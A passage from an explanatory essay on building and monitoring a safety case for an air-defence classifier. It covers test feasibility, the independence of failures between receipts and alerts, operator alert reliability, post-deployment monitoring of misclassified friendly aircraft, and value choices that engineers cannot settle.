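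| The operator must not approve a shot based on an old list | Alert and training | 1 in 10 | 30 | Trigger alerts during drills |

These tests are feasible. A crew might run 100 changes of code in a week of exercises, whereas waiting for 100 monthly changes would take more than eight years. Testing the classifier to the same overall limit would be much harder, because it must classify whatever the enemy sends.

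The safety case then has to connect the results, and its weakest step is the claim that the receipts and the alert fail independently. A device that wrongly records having the new list might send a false receipt and suppress the alert. If so, the alert would add no protection, and the outdated codes would cause 0.03 shots a year, ten times their allowance. The engineers could avoid this by having the alert take the date of the latest change directly from the airspace office. The safety case would also need a claim about hostile drones, since waiting for receipts gives an enemy longer to use a stolen code.

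Once the defence is in service, the base has to check the assumptions behind these figures. Accidents at this limit would happen only about once in 167 years, too rarely to wait for, so the base has to count the friendly aircraft that the classifier mislabels. If the assumptions hold, there should be about ten a year, and the chance of recording 20 or more would be only about 0.3 per cent. A count of 20 would therefore give the commander good reason to withdraw permission to fire while engineers investigated. Any near miss that matched no known scenario would go back to the STPA team.

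This last stage, monitoring, is the most likely to lapse. Gregorian and Yoo's interviewees said that meaningful risk tracking stops once a programme ends or the product has been built. The procurement office would therefore need to assign the monitoring to a named person and pay for it in the original contract.

Even if everyone does this work, the procedure depends on choices that engineers cannot make. The government set the limit of one in 10,000, and a different limit would change every target in the table. The calculation also provides no way to weigh a pilot's life against the lives of people on the ground. If an attack makes it impossible to protect both to the required standard, the commander has to choose.

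The figures for people are less certain than those for equipment. Operators who miss one alert in ten during a drill might miss half in a raid. The outdated codes would then account for 0.015 shots a year, five times their allowance, even though the receipts and the software worked as well as before.

None of the 0.006 is allocated to scenarios that nobody has found. The engineers could hold back part of it as a reserve, but they would have to guess how much. An official can reduce the exposure by approving the defence at one base first, with a corridor where it cannot fire, but the pilots at that base will bear the risk of whatever the analysts missed.
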